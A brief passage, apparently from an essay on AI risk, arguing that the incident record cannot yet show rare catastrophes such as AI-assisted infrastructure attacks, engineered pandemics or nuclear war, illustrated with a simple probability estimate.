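The record also cannot include disasters that have not happened yet. If attacks in which AI helped to cut off a city's power or water occurred once a year on average, there would still be a more than one-in-four chance of seeing none in fifteen months. Much rarer disasters, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war, could become several times more likely without appearing in the record for decades.
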